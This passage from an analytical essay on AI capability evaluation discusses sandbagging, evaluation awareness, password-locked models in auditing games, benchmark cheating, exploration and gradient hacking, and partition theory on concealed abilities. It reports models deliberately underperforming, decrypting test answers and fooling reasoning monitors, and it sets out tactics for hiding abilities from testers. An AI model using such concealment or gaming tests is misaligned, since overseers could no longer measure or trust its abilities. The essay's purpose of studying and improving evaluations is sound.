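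The results may differ from those of the auditing game because of the type of example used. A solution to a programming problem shows the model at length how to work, while the answer to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter. Greenblatt and colleagues had also needed a few hundred examples for multiple-choice questions. The models and training procedures differed too. Fine-tuning remains a strong method, but success on one set of planted abilities doesn't guarantee success on another.

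### What planted abilities can show

Researchers can disprove a claim that a method always finds hidden abilities by planting an ability in a model and showing that the method misses it. Transcript analysis missed Cedar, for example, so a transcript with no signs of sandbagging does not rule it out. Finding a planted ability is weaker evidence that a method works in general, because a model that hides an ability on its own may differ from one that researchers trained to hide it.

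Greenblatt and colleagues name several possible differences between password-locked models and natural cases. A password-locked model may follow one simple rule, while a natural case could depend on context in complicated ways. Their training also made the hidden skill unusually prominent in the model, which may have made it easy to bring out. And their locked models at least attempted the tasks, so reinforcement learning had something to reward, which it would not have with a model that never produced a good attempt.

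Taylor and colleagues add that Cedar and Oak never had to reason about whether to hold back, because training had already determined this. A model without such training might have to work out when and how to underperform, and its written reasoning could reveal this, which may make real sandbagging easier to detect. Real sandbagging could also be harder to remove if the model adapted to the tester's efforts, for example by doing well whenever it seemed to be in training and holding back elsewhere. The game involved ten models, including those in the practice round, and one detecting team, so it does not give a detection rate for new models.

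A model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal sandbagging either. Cacioli cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which 16–36% of advanced models' attempts to sandbag deceived a monitor that read their reasoning.

### Do released models hold back on tests?

A model can sandbag of its own accord only if it has some indication that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien uses the title phrase to mean an AI system's ability to detect a test, and writes that advanced models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability.

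This awareness of being tested has grown during training. In a talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluator Apollo Research compared an early and a late version of a model from one long reinforcement learning run at OpenAI. Signs of awareness rose from 2% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one. OpenAI found that reasoning about being tested increased in o3 and later models during training meant to improve their capabilities. It acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.

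Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the company's tests of the model, gives more recent figures. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit examined behaviour in general, so 43% is not a rate of sandbagging.

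Recognising a test can raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model realised it was taking a particular test of web research, then found and decrypted the answers. Telling a model that it is being tested may also reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the older Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative. A model that stops cheating may well score lower, but it isn't withholding an ability that the test was meant to measure.

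*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the middle of long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in OpenAI's tests than in comparable situations in production. A follow-up experiment suggests that at least part of this gap may come from misunderstanding the task, although it looks like sandbagging. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured changed their success rates substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rates in opposite directions. The gap was also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

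The nearest thing to sandbagging in a released model is a reported pattern in OpenAI's Astra. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites a report that Astra covertly underperforms on safety research, and describes models that show less ability on tests of safety than on tests of capability. The pattern, if real, matters a great deal because developers want to use such models for safety research. But models could also perform differently on the two kinds of test because they misread the tests' purpose, as in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. To rule that out, testers would have to show that Astra still underperforms when it has correctly understood the task.

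The evidence that models underperform deliberately is therefore strongest in artificial scenarios like the one with the developer's note, where the reason to hold back is explicit and researchers can remove it. Evidence that released models recognise tests is much stronger than evidence that they use that recognition to hide abilities.

### When the developer does the withholding

Developers withhold abilities too, often openly and for good reasons. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, or send some requests to a different model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June 2026, had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's launch announcement. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor complained that outside evaluators could not tell whether Fable 5 had failed a task or a safeguard had blocked it.

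Anthropic's account and Kapoor's complaint are compatible, because a safeguard can work exactly as its developer intends and still make test results ambiguous. Suppose a product is tested on 100 hacking tasks. The strong model answers 60 of them and gets 50 right, while safeguards send the other 40 to a weaker model, which gets 10 right. The evaluator sees only the combined score of 60%.

That score is accurate for the product, but the strong model's score could be anything from 50% to 90%, depending on how many of the 40 rerouted tasks it would have solved. An evaluator who doesn't know which model gave each answer can't work out this range. The strong model's 83% success rate on the first 60 tasks may not hold for the other 40. The safeguards presumably rerouted those because they looked dangerous, and such tasks may be unusually hard or unusually easy for the model. To measure its success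 rate on them, someone would have to run it without the safeguards.

The same test can therefore support a claim about the product without settling a claim about the model. A customer who wants to know whether the product will help with security work needs only the product's score, but someone assessing the danger also needs to know what the model can do, because an attacker might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights.

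Safeguards trained into the model itself are harder to classify. Greenblatt and colleagues cite growing evidence that many methods intended to remove dangerous abilities only hide them, and that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's restrictions, can often bring them back. New jailbreaks appear regularly, so testing with known ones gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model answers a dangerous question poorly instead of refusing, a tester may not be able to tell whether the safety training removed the knowledge, taught the model to hide it, or had nothing to do with the poor answer.

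A dishonest developer could exploit that uncertainty. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions from regulators. Tice and colleagues count underperformance arranged by the developer as sandbagging, even if the model has no aims of its own. A disclosed safeguard is different because testers know it exists, even if they can't see when it operates.

A developer might also cause sandbagging by accident. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a shallow attempt to unlearn a dangerous ability might leave the ability in place but hidden. Training that penalised only open refusals could have a similar effect, because a model might learn to give a poor answer instead of refusing. The developer would then not know about the hidden ability either, and would report the low score in good faith.

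## What a failed test can and cannot show

A developer who reports a low score in good faith can still read too much into it. Passing a test gives a lower bound on a system's ability, which is evidence that it can do at least that much. Calling a system safe usually requires an upper bound, which is evidence that it can do no more than that. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests of behaviour can establish lower bounds but not upper bounds, however thorough the testers are.

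Barnett and Thiergart give an example from computer security. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. When a project called Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them with several. The original 5% was correct as a lower bound on the model's ability but far too low as an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers have no principled way to tell when they have brought out everything a model can do.

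Testing each component skill of a dangerous task separately doesn't rule out that a model can do the task. A model that narrowly fails every test may look safe, yet it might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt while it works.

Lower bounds have limits too. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same source. But attackers don't choose their targets from a test set, and the model may do better or worse on the targets they choose.

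### How far a failure lowers the probability

A failed test can be evidence that a model lacks an ability, but it doesn't set an upper bound on what the model can do. The evidence is stronger when a model with the ability would have been more likely to pass.

Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that a cooperative model with the ability would show it in their test 80% of the time. Models without it never pass. Of 1,000 such models, 300 have the ability and 60 of those fail, as do all 700 that lack it. A model that fails therefore has about an 8% chance (60/760) of having the ability.

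Now suppose that half of the models with the ability would hide it perfectly. All 150 of these fail, as do 30 of the other 150, so the probability that a failing model has the ability is 180/880, or about 20%. If the testers improve their elicitation until it never misses a cooperative model, those 30 no longer fail, but the probability only falls to 150/850, or about 18%.

Further tests help a lot in the first case but hardly at all in the second. The table is based on the assumptions that each test uses a different method and that each method independently has an 80% chance of success with a cooperative model that has the ability.

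| Tests failed | Probability of the ability if every model cooperates | Probability if half of the able models hide it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 17.8% |

Treating failed tests as independent tends to overstate the evidence that a model lacks an ability. Running the same method for longer is not a new test, so a lack of improvement with more effort is only weak evidence about whether the model would succeed with other methods.

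In general, let p be the probability before the test and h the share of able models that would hide the ability. Even with flawless elicitation, the probability after any number of failures cannot fall below

> ph / (ph + 1 − p)

If there is a 30% chance before the test that a model has an ability, a failed test brings that chance below 1% only if the probability that a model with the ability would hide it, h, is below about 2.4%. We can't estimate h from the test scores alone, because a model that hides the ability and a model that lacks it both fail, so the estimate has to come from other evidence.

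Concealment weakens a pass as evidence much less than it weakens a failure. Suppose that 1% of the models without the ability pass anyway, through luck or a shortcut. A pass then raises the probability that a model has the ability from 30% to 97% if every model cooperates, and to 94% if half of those with the ability hide it.

### Partition theory

The calculation assumes that a model could hide an ability perfectly. Mahran works out when this is possible in principle, using a theory of what testers and models can tell apart.

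An agent's *partition* sorts all possible inputs into cells, where two inputs share a cell if the agent can't tell them apart. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair the other separates. The theory's main assumption is that an agent's reply depends only on what it perceives of the input, so it gives the same reply to every input in a cell. Testers have partitions too, and they can't mark a difference they don't notice.

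An invented example with four cards as inputs shows the main results. The cards are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The tester sees colours but not shapes. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the tester sends a card and accepts any card in reply that looks the same to the tester. Three models take the test. The first sees both colour and shape but conceals that it sees shape, the second sees only colour, and the third sees only shape.

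| Card sent | Reply of the concealing model | Reply of the colour-only model | Reply of the shape-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Red circle | Red circle | Red circle |
| Red square | Red circle | Red circle | Red square |
| Blue circle | Blue circle | Blue circle | Red circle |
| Blue square | Blue circle | Blue circle | Red square |

The concealing model and the colour-only model both pass on all four cards. The tester can conclude that they see colour, but learns nothing about whether they see shape. The shape-only model fails on both blue cards. It has to fail on at least one card, because the red circle and the blue circle look the same to it and it gives them the same reply. If it picked colours at random instead, it would have at most a one in four chance of passing on both circles, and less than a one in a thousand chance of passing every time if the tester sent each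 circle five times.

A tester who took failure as a sign of concealment would accuse the shape-only model, which is performing as well as it can, and clear the one that is concealing something. Mahran proves that this holds for any model that conceals as effectively as the one in the table, provided the tester tries every input.

The proof that a sharper model can play a duller one is short. Let W be a weaker model, P_W(s) what it perceives in an input s, and E_W the rule that turns its perception into a reply. A model S that is at least as sharp can work out what W would perceive by ignoring any extra distinctions in its own perception. If c stands for that step, then P_W(s) = c(P_S(s)), and S can reply with

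> E_W(c(P_S(s))) = E_W(P_W(s))

which is exactly what W would have said. No such step exists in the other direction, because a model can discard distinctions but can't recover ones it never made.

Suppose a new tester sees shapes as well as colours. The concealing model and the colour-only model now both fail on the squares, and the new tester still can't tell which of them can't see shape and which is hiding that it can. Their replies are identical, so asking more questions doesn't help, whether the questions are random or adapted to earlier answers. A tester who sees more does catch less careful concealment. If the concealing model had matched the colour-only model only in what the first tester could see, and had replied to a red square with a red square, the new tester would have found out that it sees shape.

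Part of this is nearly a truism, since no test of replies can distinguish two systems that always reply alike. The proof also shows that a more capable system can imitate a less capable one, but not the reverse, so concealment is a much bigger problem for upper bounds on capability than for lower bounds.

### The limits of the theory

Telling inputs apart is necessary for an ability but not sufficient. A program that only copies its input can tell all inputs apart and pass any test that asks it to repeat them, but it can do nothing else. A test of whether a model can tell inputs apart can therefore rule out an ability but not establish it. A model that can't distinguish a vulnerable program from its repaired version will misjudge at least one of them, but a model that can distinguish them may still not know how to exploit the flaw.

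The proof also shows only that a rule for imitating the weaker model exists, not that the stronger model can find or compute it. Convincing errors may take more skill than right answers, as with the deliberate mistakes in Turing's game. Cedar managed a close imitation in the auditing game because its makers had trained it to. Mahran notes that a clumsy imitator is not automatically exposed. It behaves differently from its target, but it may look like some other weak model. A tester can call the result suspicious only by assuming something about how honest models fail, such as that they rarely miss easy questions while solving hard ones.

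Real models differ from partitions in other ways. They may separate two inputs only to some degree, they may remember earlier questions, and nobody can test them on every input. These complications make it harder to prove that a weak model is weak, and they don't give testers a way to recognise an exact imitation.

The result applies to a model that stays the same throughout the test. Fine-tuning or adding noise produces a different model, which may no longer conceal anything. These methods can therefore expose abilities that questions alone cannot.

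### If the model cooperates

Mahran calls a model cooperative if it passes the echo test whenever its partition allows it to. When such a model fails, the tester learns that the model can't separate some pair of inputs, which is a kind of upper bound on its ability. To be cooperative, a model must be willing to pass and must also understand what the tester will accept. The agents that Hsu and Arnesen studied apparently went wrong in part because they misread what a test was for.

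Asking a model whether it is doing its best adds little. A tester can disprove a model's claim to see a difference that it can't see, but no test of its behaviour can refute a false claim that it doesn't see one, provided the model behaves accordingly.

Indirect evidence is more useful. Models' scores often improve fairly smoothly as developers make them larger or train them longer, so a sudden dip in one skill is a reason to investigate. If a model holds back on a few tasks, its scores there will stand out against the rest. A model that holds back on many tasks will also do badly at work its developer is training it to do well, and the training may remove the habit. A general skill such as programming would therefore be hard to hide for long. The argument is weaker for skills with no track record. Nobody knows how well a new model should do at fooling a probe, so a low score would not stand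 out.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that people who misuse a model can use only the abilities that people are able to elicit, so testers assessing this risk only need to be better at elicitation than the attackers. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. If they still fail to elicit an ability, they have a reasonable upper bound on what weaker attackers can get out of the model. A tester-relative definition fits misuse well because the risk depends on other people's ability to use the model.

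Such a bound doesn't last if outsiders obtain the weights, or if they discover a better scaffold and the developer doesn't test again. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current testing establishes the bound even for the present, since testers probably miss some routes to harm and elicit too little of the model's ability on others. The bound also doesn't cover a model that pursues its own aims, because that model might use abilities that no person has managed to elicit.

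### If training overcomes concealment

It should be harder for a model to hide an ability while testers are training it to use that ability. Training penalises wrong answers or replaces them with right ones, which tends to remove whatever produced the wrong answers. How well this works depends on the training method.

| What the testers do | How a model could still hide the ability |
|---|---|
| Use prompts alone | It recognises the test and answers badly |
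| Reward successful attempts (reinforcement learning) | It never makes a successful attempt, so the testers have nothing to reward |
| Fine-tune on correct solutions to tasks of the same kind | It prevents the training from changing the relevant behaviour |

Testers who use only prompts cannot rely on disguising the test, because some things are easier to recognise than to fake. For example, a model could hide an ability until it saw the factors of a particular enormous number, and treat every conversation without them as a test. It could check the factors by multiplying them, while the testers might have no way to find them. However, the model would also rarely get to use the ability.

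Researchers call the trick in the second row exploration hacking. The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on a few human solutions first, so that some of its attempts succeed and reinforcement learning can improve on them. This may work even if people can provide only mediocre solutions. But the model must not be able to tell which tasks people can demonstrate, or it could cooperate on those and hold back on the rest.

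Gradient hacking, the trick in the third row, looks much harder. Training adjusts each weight in the direction that makes the right answer more probable. To resist this, a model would have to predict how changes to its weights would affect its processing, and arrange that processing so that the concealment survived. Access to its own weights, or to notes that persist through training, would make this easier. If the model has neither, fine-tuning on good examples seems the most trustworthy of the three methods.

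Fine-tuning can also fail for duller reasons, without any such feat by the model:

- Human solutions may be a poor guide to what the model does best. A program that learned the arcade game Qbert by trial and error found a bug that earned it huge scores, which it would not have learned by copying skilled players.
- The training tasks may leave out the one that matters. Suppose that testers divide ten dangerous tasks at random into five for training and five for testing, and the model holds back on only one. Half the time that task will be in the test set, and the training may never touch the habit.
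- In training, the model continues solutions that somebody else wrote, but in the test it continues its own. If it can tell the difference, it may imitate the solutions faithfully and still hold back later. Testers can make this harder by splicing human passages into the model's own work.
- A model that can learn on the job for a month may have abilities that no practical course of fine-tuning would reproduce.

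Barnett and Thiergart write, "We can't train on examples we don't have." For abilities beyond those of any person, such as discovering a new class of security flaw, the testers may have no solutions to train on.

Experiments with planted abilities give limited support to fine-tuning as a way to reveal what a model can do. Researchers can check whether fine-tuning restores a model to a level they have already seen, but not whether the model could have gone higher. They therefore can't run the experiment for the abilities that would worry them most, which are the ones nobody has yet seen a model use.

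Imperfect training would still help a lot. In the earlier example, half of the models with the ability would hide it. If training stopped nine out of ten of those from hiding it, and the test then caught 80% of all the able models that weren't hiding it, a failure would lower the probability that a model has the ability to about 9%. That is nearly as good as the 8% for models that all cooperate. But it is hard to know whether training would work nine times out of ten on models whose concealment nobody planted.

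### If the model is too weak to hide anything

Developers have also argued that a model lacks the skills it would need to deceive them to serious effect. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) tests for two such skills: situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of one's own situation, and stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. In one stealth challenge, the model works in customer support and can close more tickets by breaking rules that another system occasionally checks. In one awareness challenge, the model can finish a task only if it notices that its settings limit its output length and then changes them.

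Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google concluded that this tendency was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a general version of the argument. If an assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the capability levels Google tracks, Google treats the risk as acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities" needed for serious harm. The strength of this inference depends on the quality of the assessment. Google tries to test with suitable scaffolds and enough computing power, and it sets alert thresholds below its critical levels.

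A model that is good at deception could deliberately score low on a deception test, and it could do the same on tests of stealth and awareness. A second low score therefore adds little to the first, since the same concealment could explain both. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in many cases. A drop is not in itself evidence of sandbagging, since chance or a less suitable scaffold could also explain it, and the scores alone don't identify the cause.

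Testing may avoid this circularity if skills develop gradually. A model in the early stages might show some awareness before it was good enough to hide it, and developers who test often during training could then catch the first signs. Barnett and Thiergart warn that nothing guarantees such a gap. A single improvement, such as a new training method, could bring both the awareness and the ability to hide it at once.

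A model needs less skill to fail a test on purpose than to pass the stealth challenges, which ask it to carry out a devious plan over several steps without arousing suspicion. To fail a test, it need only suspect that it is being tested and give a wrong answer. Mistral Large seems to have done something like this when a developer's note gave it a reason to, long before Gemini 3 Pro struggled with the stealth challenges. Failing convincingly takes more skill, but a poor score on the challenges is still better evidence that a model can't carry out elaborate sabotage than that it can't hold back on a test.

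Anthropic (2025) similarly claimed, in a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, that the model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks. It added that it was not highly confident in its elicitation of these capabilities, and it discussed whether deception could have distorted the results. Discussing both problems is sensible in an argument from inability, because either could make the model look weaker than it is.

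Arguments from inability also become harder to make as models improve, and recent models already show signs of recognising many tests. Google's framework provides for this. Once a model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness, Google assesses it periodically and can also consider the model's tendencies and the defences around it. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

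### Why probes find presence more easily than absence

Behavioural tests can't distinguish the concealing model from the colour-only one, but examining their internal activity might. If the concealing model's internal activity differs between a red circle and a red square, a probe that detects the difference shows that the model tells the two cards apart, whatever it replies.

A probe that finds no difference is much less informative than one that does. Mahran treats a probe as another observer with a limited partition, which may merge internal states that the model keeps apart. Suppose the model's activity consists of two numbers, (1, 0) for the red circle and (1, 5) for the red square. A probe that reads only the first number gets 1 both times and misses the difference. Real models have many thousands of these numbers, and a probe usually tests for one pattern in some of them.

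A probe can show that a distinction is absent only if it captures all the information in the activity it reads, and that activity includes everything that could affect the reply. If two inputs then produced exactly the same activity, the model could not treat them differently. But different inputs nearly always produce some difference in a large network's activity. It is harder to tell whether the model can use that difference, and a researcher who has found no use for it may have overlooked one.

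Evidence that an ability is present also needs careful interpretation. The probes in the auditing game reacted to harmless verbal habits, so a probe may not detect what its label suggests. Even a correctly interpreted signal shows only that the model represents something, not that the model can use it.

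## Definitions that state the effort and access behind a claim

A failed test is better evidence of what similar testers could get out of a model than of what the model can do at all. One way to replace the tester-relative definition is therefore to keep its relativity and make it explicit. Instead of "M can do X", the claim becomes:

> M does X at rate r for someone with access a, budget b, skill k and data d.

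Access may mean a chat window, a fine-tuning service, or the model's weights. The budget covers money, computing power, time and the number of attempts. Skill means knowledge of methods, and data means solved examples and similar material. Whoever makes the claim also has to state the tasks and how they are graded.

Let E(a, b, k, d) be the set of methods that such a person could find and carry out, and s(e) the share of tasks that M passes under method e. Then

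> r = the largest s(e) over all e in E(a, b, k, d)

Unlike the basic schema, this definition has no threshold, so people with different needs can set their own thresholds for the same rate. It also refers to a type of person rather than a particular tester, so the rate is a fact about the model even if nobody of that type has tested it. A tester of that type can still run a bad test and get the rate wrong.

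The definition gives several claims about the hypothetical model that scores 3%, 40% or 85% at finding security flaws, and they are all true at once. Everyone listed in the table has one attempt at each task.

| Person | Access | Skill | Data | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Chat window | Asks plainly | A few solved tasks | 3% |
| The same journalist after reading a guide to prompting | Chat window | Puts worked examples in the prompt | A few solved tasks | 40% |
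| Company without the solutions | Weights | Can also fine-tune | A few solved tasks | 40% |
| Company with the solutions | Weights | Can also fine-tune | 100 solutions | 85% |

The basic schema left it unclear whether a journalist "can try" a method they have never heard of. Here the guide changes only the journalist's skill, and it adds 37 points.

### Usable information

Information theory has a precedent for this kind of definition. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that depends on what the observer can compute. Shannon's standard measure, mutual information, measures what one thing reveals about another to an observer with unlimited computing power. Given the public key, such an observer could work out a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. By this measure, the encrypted text therefore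 contains as much information as the plain text, although hardly anyone could read it.

Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer can use. A rule f gives a probability to each possible answer y, either after seeing the message x or without it. With surprise in bits, as in the bit counts for fine-tuning,

> H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average surprise that any rule in V achieves with the message
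>
> H_V(Y) = the smallest average surprise that any rule in V achieves without it
>
> I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The last quantity is the usable information. Xu and colleagues also require that the observer be able to ignore the message, so it is never negative.

Suppose an enemy chooses one of four equally likely plans and sends an encrypted message naming it. Without the message, an observer's lowest possible average surprise at the plan is 2 bits. An observer with the key can read the plan and has no surprise left, so the message holds 2 bits of usable information for that observer. It holds none for an observer who lacks the key and can only guess, and 1 bit for an observer who can rule out two of the plans from the message's length.

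When V contains every possible rule, the measure equals Shannon's. Adding rules to V can never increase the remaining surprise, just as extra methods of elicitation can't lower a model's best score. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its Shannon information but makes more of it usable. Similarly, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a neural network's internal activity may contain full information about an answer in a form so convoluted that a simple predictor can use little of it.

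Xu and colleagues write that their measure is "explicit about the assumptions (as a feature instead of a bug)". A claim about a model has the same merit when it states the tester's effort and access. The model's weights are like an encrypted message, and a good prompt or a set of solutions is like the key.

But the comparison also shows that such a definition can go wrong, because it takes the best rule in V whether or not the observer knows which rule that is. Suppose the key is a four-digit number and V contains all 10,000 rules of the form "decrypt with this key". One of them works, so the whole message counts as usable even for someone who has never seen the key. A chat window likewise accepts every possible prompt, including the best one. Access alone therefore can't determine E, so the definition needs skill as a separate index. A large budget can partly make up for missing skill, since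 someone who can try all 10,000 keys doesn't need to know the right one.

### What the budget has to include

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) quantifies this trade-off between knowledge and effort exactly. It defines the least work a system needs to reach a given level of performance when the extra information it receives stays within a fixed limit. In one example, a program searches for the only string of n bits that passes a check. If it learns the first λ bits, it has at most 2^(n−λ) strings left to test. For n = 20, that is 1,048,576 strings without a hint and 1,024 with a ten-bit hint. A claim that a system needed little work is therefore hard to interpret unless it also states what data the system received, because a detailed hint may have removed most of the work.

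Sunehag also separates the work of obtaining a capability from the work of using it. A chess endgame table takes a lot of computing to build but almost none to consult. The same distinction applies to elicitation. Suppose an expert who charges $200 an hour writes the 100 solutions in 100 hours. The first company pays $20,000, plus the cost of training, to reach 85%. If it then publishes the fine-tuned weights, everyone else can reach 85% for the price of running them. Anyone stating a budget should therefore specify whether it covers inventing and preparing the method or starts from what is already public. For misuse, the cost of starting from public work may matter more, because only one person has to pay for the earlier work.

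### Whose effort should count

Nobody can test every combination of access, budget, skill and data, so a claim needs a reference tester. One choice is the evaluator, in which case the rate is the best result the evaluator could get. Evaluators know what they did, so they can state the indices accurately, but their resources may differ greatly from those of the people who will use the model. This choice also has a perverse effect when the rate is used to measure safety, because an evaluator who cuts the elicitation budget gets a lower rate, which makes the model look safer.

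Choosing the most capable plausible misuser connects the claim to a particular harm. A developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes this approach and calls for extrapolating elicitation resources to those of the actors in each threat model. The review rightly calls for more detail on those resources, because a criminal who gets 40% with a chat window would justify very different precautions from a government that gets 85% with stolen weights.

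Evaluators normally have to stand in for the misuser. In tests without fine-tuning, this depends on the model not gaming the evaluation, which *When can we trust model evaluations?* calls the key assumption. Suppose the invented model recognises the university's test and scores 5% instead of 40%. A misuser with the same access, budget, skill and data would still get 40%. The indexed claim "5% for someone with these resources" would be false, even though the university reported its result and resources correctly.

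#### The model as its own tester

Both of these choices miss abilities that a model withholds for its own purposes, because they assume that a person has to bring the ability out. Suppose a model can break into computers but answers badly whenever anyone asks it to, whether the person is an evaluator or a criminal. Its success rate is close to zero for both, and the criminal gains little from it. But if breaking in would serve the model's own aims, it could do so without anyone's prompt, examples or training, whenever it had the means to act and chose to. The relevant rate for this danger is how often the model would succeed if it pursued X for its own purposes.

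The indices then describe the model's circumstances. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, call the resources and opportunities open to a system its available affordances, and use them to distinguish three sets of capabilities:

- **Absolute capabilities** are what the system could do given any affordances at all. A model that knows how to browse the web has this capability even when it is offline.
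- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do now, with the affordances it has. The offline model cannot browse.
- **Reachable capabilities** also include what it could do with affordances that it could obtain from its present position. In their example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but with web access it could find a calculator.

An evaluator who takes the model as the reference tester should therefore ask about reachable capabilities. If the invented model could obtain its own weights, enough computing power and 100 solutions, it might raise its rate from 40% to 85%.

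Someone who has a model's weights and misuses it might get more out of the model than it could get out of itself. The model may have no more information than the journalist about the value of worked examples, and it can't fine-tune itself without access to its weights. The prompt-based definition of Greenblatt and colleagues covers abilities that a misaligned model could exploit, but the abilities that people with the weights could draw out need a separate claim.

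The model's own rate is also the hardest to measure, because testers can't just ask for the behaviour and count how often it occurs. They can fine-tune the model on human solutions, but Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that this can underestimate a model that does better with strategies humans don't use.

Evaluators have better prospects with tasks whose results people can check. If *the no sandbagging on checkable tasks hypothesis* is true, they could find out which of these tasks a model can do, even if it is deceptive. They would also have to identify in advance the exceptional cases where they can't rule out sandbagging. For those cases, the accurate entry for the model's own rate is "unknown", however low the other two rates are.

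### Curves in place of verdicts

A single rate describes performance with one combination of resources. Evaluators can instead hold access, skill and data fixed and report how the rate changes with the budget. Researchers already plot such curves, but Sunehag makes the curve part of the definition. A system's "grasp" of a task is the set of performance levels it can reach at each work budget, with a fixed allowance of information. One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system can reach every level the second can, using the same amount of work or less.

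Two systems' curves may cross, in which case neither dominates. Suppose model A costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, while model B costs $10 and succeeds 80% of the time. Attempts are independent, and a program recognises successes at no cost. With $5, A has a 41% chance of solving the task and B has none, because a single attempt with B costs $10. With $10, A has a 65% chance and B an 80% chance. Which model is more capable at the task therefore depends on the budget.

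Extending a curve beyond the efforts that anyone has tested needs a reason to think that the same process continues. Independence between attempts is one such reason, because the formula for repeated attempts then gives the chance of at least one success in any number of them. Sunehag compares two versions of a model whose attempts succeed 10% and 40% of the time. For a 90% chance of at least one success, the first needs 22 attempts and the second needs five. A tester who has measured the success rate of single attempts well can predict these numbers without making all the attempts.

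On real benchmarks the tasks differ in difficulty, so testers have to fit a curve. They can at least check it by fitting it to the runs that used fewer tokens and predicting the results of the larger runs they already have. If a curve fitted to runs of up to 1 million tokens correctly predicts results at 10 million, that gives some support to a prediction at 20 million, but much less to one at 10 billion.

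None of this accounts for a change of method, so anyone who reports a curve has to name the methods behind it. If the horizontal axis shows data instead of budget, the bits that Donoway and colleagues count would be a better unit than the number of examples.

*LLM Capability Limits* (2026) proposes using the gap between an inner and an outer bound to report how well an evaluation covers a model's abilities. Measured points on an effort curve belong to the inner bound, since they show what someone has achieved. An outer bound needs assumptions that connect tested abilities to untested ones, and a model that withholds an ability could make those assumptions false.

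### Comparability, decisions and unknown methods

Capability claims that specify different levels of effort and access can be compared only in some cases. If one laboratory reports 40% for a student with a chat window and another reports 60% for a company with the weights, nobody can tell from these figures which model is better. But if model A reaches 60% for the student, and model B reaches only 40% for a company that has everything the student has and more, then B can't reach more than 40% for the student, so A is better for the student. For the other cases, evaluators would have to agree on a few standard profiles of effort and access and report a rate for each.

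Leaving the indices out would make the claims look more comparable than they are. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small losses can compound. If nine settings each retain 90% of a model's full capability, and the losses multiply, only 39% remains. They caution that this is a simplification because real settings interact. They propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting such settings. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers in their audit state when the evaluation took place.

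Another objection is that regulators and developers need a yes or a no. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies and describes, among other elements, capability thresholds that call for new safeguards. An indexed claim can still give a yes or a no once someone fixes a profile and a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the answer for the invented model is no for a misuser with a chat window and yes for one with the weights and 100 solutions. The answer depends as much on the choice of misuser as on the test, and outsiders can dispute that choice only if they can see it. A developer could still choose a weak misuser to get the answer it wants, but would have to do so in public. Plotting the success rate against effort also helps, because a rate of 48% that is still rising calls for more caution than one that levelled off much earlier.

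The objection that an index doesn't cover methods not yet invented is correct, because E contains only methods that somebody could find now. In 2021, a careful tester might have accurately reported how well large language models could do arithmetic for the best-equipped people of the time. A year later, chain-of-thought prompting made that figure too low for anyone who knew about it. Adding a date to the indices keeps the old claim true but doesn't make it any more useful to someone deciding what to do about the same model today.

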